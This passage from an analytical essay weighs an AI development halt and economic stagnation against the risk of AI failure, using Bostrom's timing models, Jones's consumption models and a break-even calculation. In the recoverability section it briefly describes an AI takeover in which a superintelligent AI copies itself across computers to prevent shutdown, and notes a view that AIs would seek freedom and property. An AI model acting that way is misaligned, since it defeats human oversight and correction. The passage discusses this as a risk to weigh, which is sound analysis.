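His explanation is that people judge their living standards against their own past and against the people around them. He assumes that doing well on one comparison makes the other matter less. Not everyone can get ahead of everyone else, but in a growing economy everyone can live better than before. People who feel their own lives are improving then have less reason to resent immigrants or minorities whose lives are improving too.

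Most of the evidence is historical. Friedman, in *Economic Growth and the Moral Society*, links stagnating American incomes to the Jim Crow laws and anti-immigrant agitation of the 1880s and 1890s, and to the revived Ku Klux Klan and restrictive immigration laws of the 1920s. South Korea grew quickly from the early 1960s and became a democracy decades later. The Forward's *Promoting Economic Growth Is An Investment in Societal Mores* notes that the Nazi Party won 2.8 percent of the German vote in 1928, before the Depression. The party won 37 percent in July 1932.

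Several cases fit the theory badly. Congress passed its harshest immigration law in 1924, when American output was growing quickly, although farmers were struggling. Friedman calls the 1930s a major exception, because the Depression made American society more open. In 2006 he expected China to become more liberal and democratic if its incomes kept rising. Incomes there have roughly tripled since then, but the government has become more repressive.

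The German case also involved a sudden slump in which millions of people lost their jobs, so it is better evidence about depressions than about stagnation. Italy may be a closer comparison, because its output per person was about the same in 2019 as in 2000. It remained a democracy, though many voters turned to populist parties. Stagnation probably makes politics nastier, but nobody knows by how much, or whether people would get used to stagnation after a few generations.

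### Slow growth as a success

Dietrich Vollrath, an economist at the University of Houston, thinks slow growth can be a sign that things have gone well. Clancy's *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown* describes Vollrath's explanation of why US output per person grew by 2.25 percent a year in the second half of the twentieth century but by only 1 percent a year in the first 20 years of the twenty-first. Vollrath attributes much of the difference to smaller families, which slowed the growth of the workforce, and to a shift in spending towards services. Families shrank partly because women had more control over their lives, and people could spend more on services because goods had become cheap.

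Vollrath (2020), in *Slow economic growth is a sign of success*, warns against worrying about growth lost "because of the things that went right". Clancy, in *The Slowdown We Wanted*, adds that slow growth is not good in itself. People gave up some growth for something else they valued, and governments can still try to speed up growth in other ways.

Vollrath's argument is a good reply to anyone who treats every slowdown as a failure, but it is less relevant to centuries of stagnation, because it explains a fall to 1 percent growth, at which income still rises 2.7-fold in a century. Also, couples who want a small family don't intend to leave everyone else with fewer inventions, even if that is one result.

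John Stuart Mill went further than Vollrath in defending a steady state. He disliked a society in which everyone struggles to get ahead, and he thought the richest countries needed a fairer distribution of wealth more than extra production. Friedman believes growth softens rivalry between people, whereas Mill saw the pursuit of wealth as a cause of it.

When Mill published this argument in 1848, life expectancy in England was about 40 years, and roughly one baby in seven died before its first birthday. If technology had stopped there, nobody would have had antibiotics or a polio vaccine. But Mill wanted people to keep improving their tools, so his argument is a reasonable defence of living with constant wealth, but not of ending medical progress.

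### How much risk a longer life is worth

For people alive now, medical progress could matter far more than income. Bostrom's 2026 models of when to launch superintelligence use a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts people who may come to exist.

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, Bostrom assumes, people have 40 years left to live on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

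(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97 percent. By this standard alone, almost any risk of extinction short of near certainty is acceptable.

Some of Bostrom's assumptions affect the highest acceptable risk much more than others. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic case | 97% |
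| The treatments arrive 20 years after the launch | 95% |
| A successful launch has only a 10% chance of bringing the long lives | 77% |
| People value each future year 3% less than the year before | 44% |
| A successful launch adds only 20 years of life | 33% |

Slow clinical trials therefore make little difference, as long as most people live to see the results. It matters far more whether AI can defeat ageing at all and whether people care about the distant years of their own lives. Few people would risk the next 40 years of their lives for a small chance of being alive in the year 3000.

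### The best delay

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom's timing model uses five quantities:

- m0 is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, 1/40 or 0.025.
- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.
- p0 is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.
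- t is the number of years until the launch.

A person's remaining life expectancy is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0t))/m0 + e^(−m0t) × (1 − p0e^(−rt))/m1

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best launch date is the one where waiting slightly longer neither raises nor lowers E. Setting the derivative of E to zero and cancelling the common factors gives

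p0e^(−rt) = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

The left side is the remaining risk from AI. Once it has fallen to the value on the right, further waiting costs more life than it saves. Solving for t gives the best delay:

t* = (1/r) ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately. If safety improves by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk drops to about 19 percent. That takes about eight months from a starting risk of 20 percent, and about nine years from 50 percent.

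| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 26 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 20 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.7 years |

These delays are far shorter than the ones that maximise humanity's chance of survival. In the earlier example, where a 50 percent risk falls by 5 percent a year, the best wait for survival was about 110 years. Bostrom's formula gives nine years, because an average person's yearly risk of dying is 2.5 percent, 250 times the yearly hazard to humanity in that example.

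The best delay also depends on age and health. If the risk again starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, someone with 10 years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left about 13 years. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose.

In a more detailed model, Bostrom lets the pace of safety research vary. He expects it to be fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it, because researchers can then test the system itself. A pause of a few months or years at that point would often be worth more than the same pause earlier. An AI halt that stopped developers from building such a system would come too early to have this benefit.

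### Three doubts about Bostrom's premises

Even superintelligence might be unable to extend life greatly, or might take much longer to do so than Bostrom assumes. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, and safety improved by 10 percent a year, the best delay would rise from eight months to about 11 years for a starting risk of 20 percent, and from nine years to about 20 years for a starting risk of 50 percent. Medicine might also progress without advanced AI. Bostrom acknowledges that if people expected age-related decline to slow by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI could make sense, because most of them would still be alive.

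The second doubt is about counting only existing people's years of life. Besides a long life for themselves, most people want their children to outlive them, and many want humanity to continue. Bostrom replies that people care about their parents as well as their children, so concern for family roughly cancels out. That is plausible for the choice between launching in five years and in ten, but less convincing for extinction, which would kill everyone's parents and children together.

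The third doubt starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. A 97 percent chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people. Critics object that the simple model would therefore accept killing 97 percent of humanity to give the other 3 percent very long lives, which nearly everyone would find monstrous. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider Bostrom's gamble even worse, because the 3 percent who survived the killing, about 250 million people, could have descendants.

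One can answer that deliberately killing people is different from allowing a dangerous technology, and that a policy is not automatically acceptable because it raises life expectancy. Bostrom says that his models do not support any particular policy on their own. These replies are fair, but anyone who makes them accepts the critics' main point that we cannot decide how much risk of extinction to accept from life expectancy alone.

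### When extra income adds little

Higher income is a much weaker reason to risk extinction than longer life is. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) uses a number, γ, to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, but if γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being can never exceed a fixed limit.

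Jones values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, based on American estimates of about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for yearly consumption. With these figures and a γ of 2, a year at 7.2 times today's income is only about 7 percent better than a year at 1.6 times today's income. If γ is 1, it is about 23 percent better. By this measure, a century of slow growth reduces well-being far less than the difference in income suggests.

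In Jones's first model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction for each year people use it. If γ is 1, the best choice is to use it for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one in three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk. They should eventually stop because the richer they get, the less they gain from further growth and the more they would lose if they went extinct. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they should not use the AI at all with either value of γ.

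In his second model, people face the risk of extinction once, when they adopt the AI. Consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI and by 10 percent with it. If γ is 2, the gamble is worthwhile only when the risk of extinction is below 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption would raise that limit to just 7.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, the limit rises to 29 percent, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does.

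Jones leaves out the option of waiting for safer AI. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds it. After correcting an error in the code, Houlden reported that some pause is best in certain cases. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the death of 10 percent of the population, the same assumption Bostrom's critics attack. Jones notes that people who reject it would accept less risk.

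Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter result. They assume that AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year and that people discount the future by 3 percent a year. If γ is 1, society should accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45 percent. If γ is 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit falls to 0.28 percent.

That second figure is probably far too low. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount that would make life barely better than death. With a γ of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If Growiec and Prettner had used Jones's value and kept their other assumptions, the limit would be about 16 percent. Tolerance for risk still falls steeply as γ rises, but it doesn't get close to zero.

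Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world should spend vastly more on AI safety. They accept that AI would be worth a larger risk if it reduced other causes of death, but caution that it could increase some of them, for instance by designing pathogens.

### The cost of delay and the cost of stagnation

People who argue against an AI halt often combine two different harms. Delay postpones whatever advanced AI would bring, including cures for the diseases of old age, while stagnation holds back the rest of technology in the meantime. Most of Bostrom's result comes from delay. His timing formula includes death rates and AI risks but not economic growth, so it would give the same answer if incomes doubled every 35 years.

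Jones's second model can be used to compare the two losses. Each figure below is the highest extinction risk worth accepting for AI that raises growth to 10 percent. The columns for 2 percent growth give his results, and those for no growth come from setting growth to zero in his formula.

| γ | 2% growth without AI | No growth without AI | 2% growth, and AI halves the death rate | No growth, and AI halves the death rate |
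|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 44% | 57% | 63% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 12% | 29% | 34% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 7% | 27% | 30% |

Replacing 2 percent growth with none raises the acceptable risk by about 4 to 9 percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 19 to 25 points. Even this comparison exaggerates the effect of stagnation on people alive today, because it assumes that growth stops at once. In the earlier example, where growth fades gradually from 0.6 percent a year, technology after 40 years is only about 6 percent less advanced than if growth had held steady. But at today's rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay, however fast the economy grew. AI could prevent only some of these deaths, and perhaps few in the first years after a launch.

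Stagnation makes delaying advanced AI more harmful in one way. If growth continued, researchers might learn to slow ageing without advanced AI, and people could then wait longer for safer systems because fewer would die in the meantime. If medical research fades, that becomes less likely, and ageing would kill as many people in each year of a halt as before.

The heaviest losses from stagnation would fall on people born a century or more from now, and a strictly person-affecting view gives those losses no weight. Someone who opposes a halt because it would harm people in 2200 therefore cannot rely on Bostrom's case for short delays, which depends on leaving those people out. Counting them makes both stagnation and extinction worse, since extinction would prevent them from ever being born.

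## Whether stagnation is easier to recover from than AI failure

If a long stagnation ended, later generations could make much of the progress it had delayed, whereas nobody could recover from extinction. For anyone who cares about future generations, the choice between an AI halt and the risk of AI failure therefore depends heavily on whether people could recover from each outcome.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

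Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. Toby Ord defines the term as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Bostrom's definition covers premature extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of intelligent life's potential for a good future. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers the two definitions essentially equivalent, because an extinct humanity has no potential left. Ord's definition does not mention permanence, but he makes clear elsewhere that the destruction must be permanent.

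Permanent stagnation fits both definitions. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom listed it as one of four kinds of existential catastrophe. He meant a future in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest control over nature achievable. A civilisation would qualify if it levelled off permanently at a comfortable standard of living, or if it collapsed and never recovered.

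A long stagnation is not an existential catastrophe if it ends well. One lasting 500 years would be a great misfortune for about twenty generations, but it could leave nearly all of humanity's possible future intact. Similarly, the Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans but was not an existential catastrophe.

Nobody can be sure that a stagnation will last forever, so the definitions need to account for uncertainty about recovery. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that people have a 1 percent chance of overthrowing. She thinks it should still count as an existential catastrophe because it makes very good futures much less likely. She therefore prefers to measure humanity's potential by its expected value, the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. An existential catastrophe is then an event that destroys a large share of that expected value, and she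 suggests that either 50 or 90 percent would be a reasonable threshold.

We can apply this test to a ban on advanced AI. Suppose that permanent stagnation and AI failure are both worth nothing compared with a future in which AI goes well. Without the ban, AI fails with probability p. With it, AI never fails, but the ban has a probability q of lasting forever. The share of expected value that the ban destroys is

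1 − (1 − q)/(1 − p)

If p is 10 percent, the ban destroys half the expected value when q reaches 55 percent. If p is 50 percent, q has to reach 75 percent. When q is smaller than p, the ban raises the expected value. A ban that governments would probably lift one day is therefore not an existential catastrophe by this standard, even if it carries some risk of becoming one.

Stagnation caused by low birth rates is harder to classify. Greaves points out that if humanity never settles other planets, there may be no particular event to call a catastrophe. The label also depends on what people could expect beforehand, even though this makes the stagnant future no better or worse for the people in it. If the world was almost certain to stagnate anyway, stagnation destroys little expected value and counts as a missed windfall rather than a catastrophe. Building safe AI would then be what Ord and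 Owen Cotton-Barratt call an existential eucatastrophe, an event about as good as an existential catastrophe is bad.

### Whether permanent stagnation loses almost everything

Some longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, argue that never building advanced AI would be nearly as bad as extinction. One version of the argument compares three futures. If AI kills everyone this century, humanity achieves none of its remaining potential. If people are too afraid to build advanced AI, they might live on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as today, until a supervolcano or an asteroid kills them. They would have achieved perhaps a billionth of their potential. If AI goes well, people might settle other star systems and achieve half of their potential, which makes the difference between a billionth and nothing negligible by comparison.

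The billionth is only an illustration, and under some assumptions it is far too high. A population of ten billion on Earth for 100,000 years would live a total of 10^15 years. The *End Notes* describe a future with ten billion people around each of 100 billion stars for 100 trillion years, which comes to 10^35 years of life. On these figures, the stagnant future is smaller by a factor of 10^20.

But that stagnant future would contain about 12.5 trillion lives of 80 years each, more than 100 times as many as have been lived so far. Extinction would prevent all of them. Whether stagnation is "nearly as bad" depends on whether we compare it with what humanity has had or with everything it might conceivably have. Someone who doubts that people will ever settle the galaxy has good reason to consider extinction far worse.

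The argument also depends on stagnation being permanent. If there is just a 1 percent chance per century that some society restarts progress, the chance that stagnation lasts 100,000 years is about 1 in 23,000. For stagnation to last that long, a fear of AI would have to persist in every society capable of building it for about eight times as long as people have farmed.

Natural disasters probably would not end the stagnation on this schedule either. If the risk of extinction from natural causes is 1 in 10,000 per century, as Ord estimates, humanity would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving for 100,000 years. Man-made dangers are more likely to destroy a stagnant civilisation before it recovers. If the chance of an existential catastrophe and the chance of restarting growth are both 1 percent per century, there is a 50 percent chance that catastrophe comes first. If the chance of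 restarting growth is instead 5 percent per century, the chance that catastrophe comes first falls to about 17 percent.

*Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* suggests classing futures in which humanity never leaves Earth as premature extinction, because nearly all the lost value comes from dying out much sooner than a spacefaring civilisation would, and very little from a lower quality of life in the meantime. On this view, a stagnation that ends in extinction after 10,000 years causes the same kind of loss as an AI that kills everyone in 2040, but stagnation leaves people far more time to avert extinction.

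*Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favors discussing extinction and stagnation separately, because extinction and collapse are bad according to many more moral theories than stagnation is. That seems sensible in a debate about an AI halt, because almost everyone objects to an AI killing them, while many people do not mind if their distant descendants never leave the solar system.

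### A delay of ten million years

Bostrom started from similarly vast numbers in his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste" but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He estimated that humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the surrounding galaxies. He still concluded that utilitarians who want to maximise total well-being should put safety ahead of speed, because reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

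Suppose civilisation could flourish for L years, each equally valuable. A delay of D years loses a share D/L of that value, while cutting existential risk by r percentage points saves r percent of it. If L is a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 percent, the same amount that cutting risk by one percentage point saves. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a one-point cut in risk could justify an even longer delay.

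By the same arithmetic, a 50-year halt loses a twenty-millionth of the future, so it is worthwhile if it reduces existential risk by more than 1 in 20 million. This assumes the halt ends. A 1 percent chance that it never ends is an expected loss of 1 percent of the future, the same as a guaranteed delay of 10 million years. If we accept Bostrom's assumptions, we should therefore worry a great deal about whether a halt becomes permanent and very little about how long it lasts.

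Barnett thinks people should not put much weight on Bostrom's argument. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he identifies four assumptions behind it and finds none of them overwhelmingly compelling:

- Twice as many resources produce twice as much value.
- Replacing everyone alive today with different people would not be bad in itself, provided that they carried on humanity's work.
- A civilisation that reaches the stars after a very long delay is as valuable as one that gets there soon.
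- Value in the distant future counts as much as value today.

Stagnation looks less bad if value does not rise in proportion to resources. If a thousand galaxies are less than a thousand times as good as one, humanity loses less by staying on Earth. Extinction would still lose everything, so rejecting proportionality weakens the longtermist case for building AI more than it weakens the case for safety.

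Discounting the future makes a much bigger difference to how long a delay is acceptable. Bostrom says his conclusion survives some discounting, but the rate has to be tiny. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a one-year delay loses about 1 percent of the future's value, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about a year. At 0.01 percent a year, the same reduction justifies a delay of about a century.

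Many philosophers reject discounting because they think suffering matters no less when it happens later. But they must still account for the chance that humanity does not survive the wait, which has the same effect in the calculation as discounting. If dangers other than AI pose a background hazard of 0.01 percent a year, reducing AI risk by one percentage point again justifies only about a century of delay. Bostrom's 10 million years would be reasonable only if those other dangers were almost absent in the meantime.

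People who reject the replaceability assumption also favour much shorter delays, as Bostrom's 2026 models do by counting only people alive now.

Barnett argues that the assumption about a delayed civilisation's value is empirically weak. Over millions of years, cultures would change and humans would evolve, so their descendants might build something that we would not value at all. He adds that people who fear that AI will end up with slightly wrong values should, to be consistent, fear the same about their own descendants. As evidence that even a few decades can have a lasting effect, he notes that East Germans still vote for socialist politicians more often than West Germans do.

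This is a strong objection to waiting 10 million years but a much weaker one to waiting 50. Values can also improve. MacAskill thinks the expected value of civilisation's survival is less than 1 percent of the value of the best future people could achieve, mainly because he worries that bad values will become locked in. Ord is more optimistic, and gives humanity about an even chance of coming close to the best future if it avoids catastrophe for the next few centuries. If MacAskill is right, a delay that improved people's values even slightly could be well worth it, though a delay under a global police state would be more likely to make them worse.

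### Four tests of recoverability

How easily people could recover from a bad outcome depends on whether anyone is left to choose, whether they still have the necessary knowledge and resources, whether they can reverse the policy or the damage, and whether reversing it gets harder with time. The table compares five outcomes on these four points.

| Outcome | People left to choose | Knowledge and resources | Reversible? | Harder with time? |
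|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year AI halt | Yes | Nearly all kept | Yes | A little |
| Century of stagnation | Yes, but perhaps fewer and older | Mostly kept | Probably | Yes |
| Permanent global ban | Yes | AI skills fade | Only if the ban's enforcers agree or lose their grip | Probably |
| Recoverable AI disaster | Yes, perhaps after many deaths | Mostly kept | Yes | Yes, if the AI is still running |
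| AI takeover | None, or people without power | Under the AI's control | Almost certainly not | Yes, quickly |

After a ten-year halt, most of today's AI researchers would still be working, and others could read their papers. Many of the chips would have worn out or become outdated, but factories could make more, so the main obstacles to a restart would be political.

After a century, all the original researchers would be dead, and written records often leave out practical skills. In the 1980s, the United States made a classified material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads. When it needed more in the 2000s, most of the experts had left and the records were poor. Engineers spent years relearning how to make it, even though they had a large budget and a sample of the finished product. AI researchers could face similar trouble if a halt also banned work on algorithms and chips.

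A smaller economy might also struggle to afford the equipment, since a single advanced chip factory costs more than 20 billion dollars. But a society that kept the knowledge and the factories could grow again without first restoring its population, because AI could do the research. A century of stagnation therefore looks recoverable as long as people are still able and allowed to build AI.

A permanent ban would take away that permission. Barnett points out that a truly permanent ban would be an existential catastrophe by definition, because an external shock might eventually kill everyone, or humans might evolve into a different species. He finds it paradoxical that people who worry about existential catastrophes would support a regime with a significant chance of causing one, though he doubts it would go that far.

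Even so, a ban needs people to keep enforcing it. Over a thousand years, about forty generations would grow up under the ban, and any of them might decide to lift it. An AI takeover would not need people's cooperation to last, because a superintelligent AI could copy itself to many computers and prevent people from switching it off. The longer it was in control, the fewer ways people would have to resist.

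The difference would be smaller if the ban's enforcers used AI themselves. Greaves describes a dictatorship that powerful AI has secretly made permanent, while its subjects keep hoping to overthrow it. A ban that let governments keep their existing AI for surveillance could be much harder to reverse than one that depended on voters and treaties, and the people living under it might not know whether they could still end it.

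AI failures also vary in how easy they are to recover from. Suppose criminals use AI to design a virus that kills ten million people, or AI agents shut down power grids for weeks before engineers regain control. The survivors could still rebuild and change course. They might respond with an AI halt, this time with much stronger public support.

They would also have learned something about the danger. In the *End Notes*, MacAskill describes someone who is 90 percent sure that civilisation has a 1 percent chance of collapsing in a given century, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is 40 percent. Their overall estimate is therefore 5 percent. If civilisation then collapses and recovers, by Bayes' theorem they should raise that estimate to about 33 percent. MacAskill warns that a realistic calculation would give a less extreme result. An AI that almost took over would likewise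 be strong evidence that the next one might succeed.

Some takeovers might leave people alive. Barnett doubts that AIs would kill everyone even if they did not care much about humans, and thinks they would be more likely to want freedom, such as the right to own property. People might then live reasonably well without being in charge. Greaves adds that if AI replaced humanity and went on to create large numbers of very good lives, this need not be an existential catastrophe from an impartial point of view. These possibilities make a takeover less bad on average, but they don't give people a way to reverse it.

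### Recovery from collapse

MacAskill is at least 95 percent confident that civilisation would recover even from a collapse to preindustrial technology, which would destroy far more than stagnation would. He lowers this to below 90 percent if people have already used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. He puts the chance of such a collapse this century at about 1 percent.

His notes give several reasons for confidence. Hiroshima had between 255,000 and 343,000 people before the atomic bomb and 357,000 by 1955. Knowledge would probably survive too. A nuclear war might spare the few countries that have no defence pact with a nuclear power, and even those have at least 230,000 libraries. As of 2010, coal near the surface contained about 7,800 exajoules of energy, slightly more than people obtained from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. A society could therefore industrialise again in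 much the same way as before.

Hiroshima's recovery is weak evidence about recovery from a global collapse, because the rest of Japan helped to rebuild the city. MacAskill acknowledges that a population that has just crashed may be worse off than one that was always small. Nobody knows whether the societies of the Americas would have industrialised if Europeans had never arrived. Survivors of a modern collapse, however, would have the advantage of knowing that industry is possible and roughly how it works.

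Stagnation may be harder to escape than a collapse, even though people would still have their cities and universities. Recovering from a collapse only requires returning to technology that people have already invented, while a stagnant society would have to invent something new, and its shrinking population may include too few researchers to do so. Preindustrial societies also tend to have many children, whereas a rich stagnant one may not.

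Stagnation under an AI halt is more like a collapse in this respect, because anyone who lifted the halt could start with the models and methods of the 2020s. MacAskill's 95 percent estimate is therefore some reason to think people could recover once they tried. But it isn't evidence that they would lift the halt, because survivors of a collapse would not face a law against rebuilding.

### A break-even model

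A simple model can combine the chance of permanence with the other risks. It is purely illustrative, and none of its numbers are forecasts. Suppose that:

- p0 is the chance of AI failure without a halt.
- p1 is the chance of AI failure after a halt.
- T is the length of the halt in years, if it ends.
- q is the chance that the halt becomes permanent.
- h is the yearly hazard of an existential catastrophe from other causes.

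Suppose also that AI failure, permanent stagnation and other existential catastrophes are all equally bad, and that safe AI ends the other dangers. Without a halt, the chance of a good future is 1 − p0. With a halt, people have to survive the wait, lift the halt and then avoid AI failure. The halt is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × e^(−hT) × (1 − p1) > 1 − p0

Solving for q gives the highest acceptable chance of permanence:

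q < 1 − e^(hT) × (1 − p0)/(1 − p1)

The table shows this limit for halts that cut the risk of AI failure in half. The first row uses MacAskill's 2022 estimate of a 3 percent chance of AI takeover this century.

| AI risk without and with a halt | h = 0.01%, 20 years | h = 0.01%, 100 years | h = 0.1%, 20 years | h = 0.1%, 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
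| 10% and 5% | 5.1% | 4.3% | 3.3% | Never worthwhile |
| 50% and 25% | 33% | 33% | 32% | 26% |

When the AI risk and the background hazard are both small, the highest acceptable chance that a halt becomes permanent is roughly the percentage-point reduction in AI risk minus the background risk during the wait. If a halt cuts AI risk from 10 to 5 percent, that limit is about 5 percent before subtracting the background risk. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a century-long wait carries a background risk of almost 10 percent, so the halt would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to end.

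People can therefore accept a substantial chance that stagnation would be permanent if they think AI failure is very likely, but not if they think it unlikely. This explains some of the disagreement between supporters and opponents of a halt, who may have the same view of stagnation and differ only about AI.

In the table, q does not depend on how long the halt lasts, but a longer halt may have more chances to become permanent. Suppose the halt has a 0.1 percent annual chance of becoming permanent, on top of an annual background hazard of 0.01 percent. If the halt would cut AI risk from 10 to 5 percent regardless of its length, it is worthwhile only if it lasts less than about 49 years. Without the annual risk of permanence, the limit would be about 540 years.

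### What the model leaves out

The model counts permanent stagnation as worth nothing, although billions of people might live good lives in it. If a permanently stagnant future is instead half as good as one in which AI goes well, the acceptable chance of permanent stagnation rises from 3.3 to about 7 percent for a 20-year halt that cuts AI risk from 10 to 5 percent, with a hazard of 0.1 percent. If stagnation is at least 90 percent as good, any chance of it is acceptable, because even a halt that never ends is no worse than a 10 percent risk of losing everything. If stagnation is only a billionth as good, the limit stays at 3.3 percent.

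Leaving out the possibility of recovering from AI failures makes the halt look better than it should. If people could recover fully from half of all AI failures, the halt in the same example would reduce the risk of an irreversible failure from 5 to only 2.5 percent. The acceptable chance of permanence would drop to about 0.6 percent. Even recoverable disasters can kill many people, and the model excludes both those deaths and deaths from disease or old age during the halt.

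The inputs are also extremely uncertain. No country has imposed an AI halt, and experts' estimates of the risk from AI range from almost nothing to near certainty. Someone who is unsure only about q, the chance of permanence, should use its average. For example, if they are 90 percent sure that q is 1 percent and otherwise think it is 40 percent, they should use 4.9 percent. That is above the 3.3 percent limit, so they should reject the 20-year halt even though they think it would probably be worthwhile.

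The inputs may also depend on each other. A strict global ban would probably prevent more secret AI projects than a loose one, which lowers p1, but it would also be harder to lift, which raises q. If a loose halt reduced AI risk from 10 to 8 percent and could not become permanent, while a strict one reduced it to 3 percent but had a 6 percent chance of becoming permanent, the loose halt would give slightly better odds of a good future (92 percent versus about 91), ignoring other dangers.
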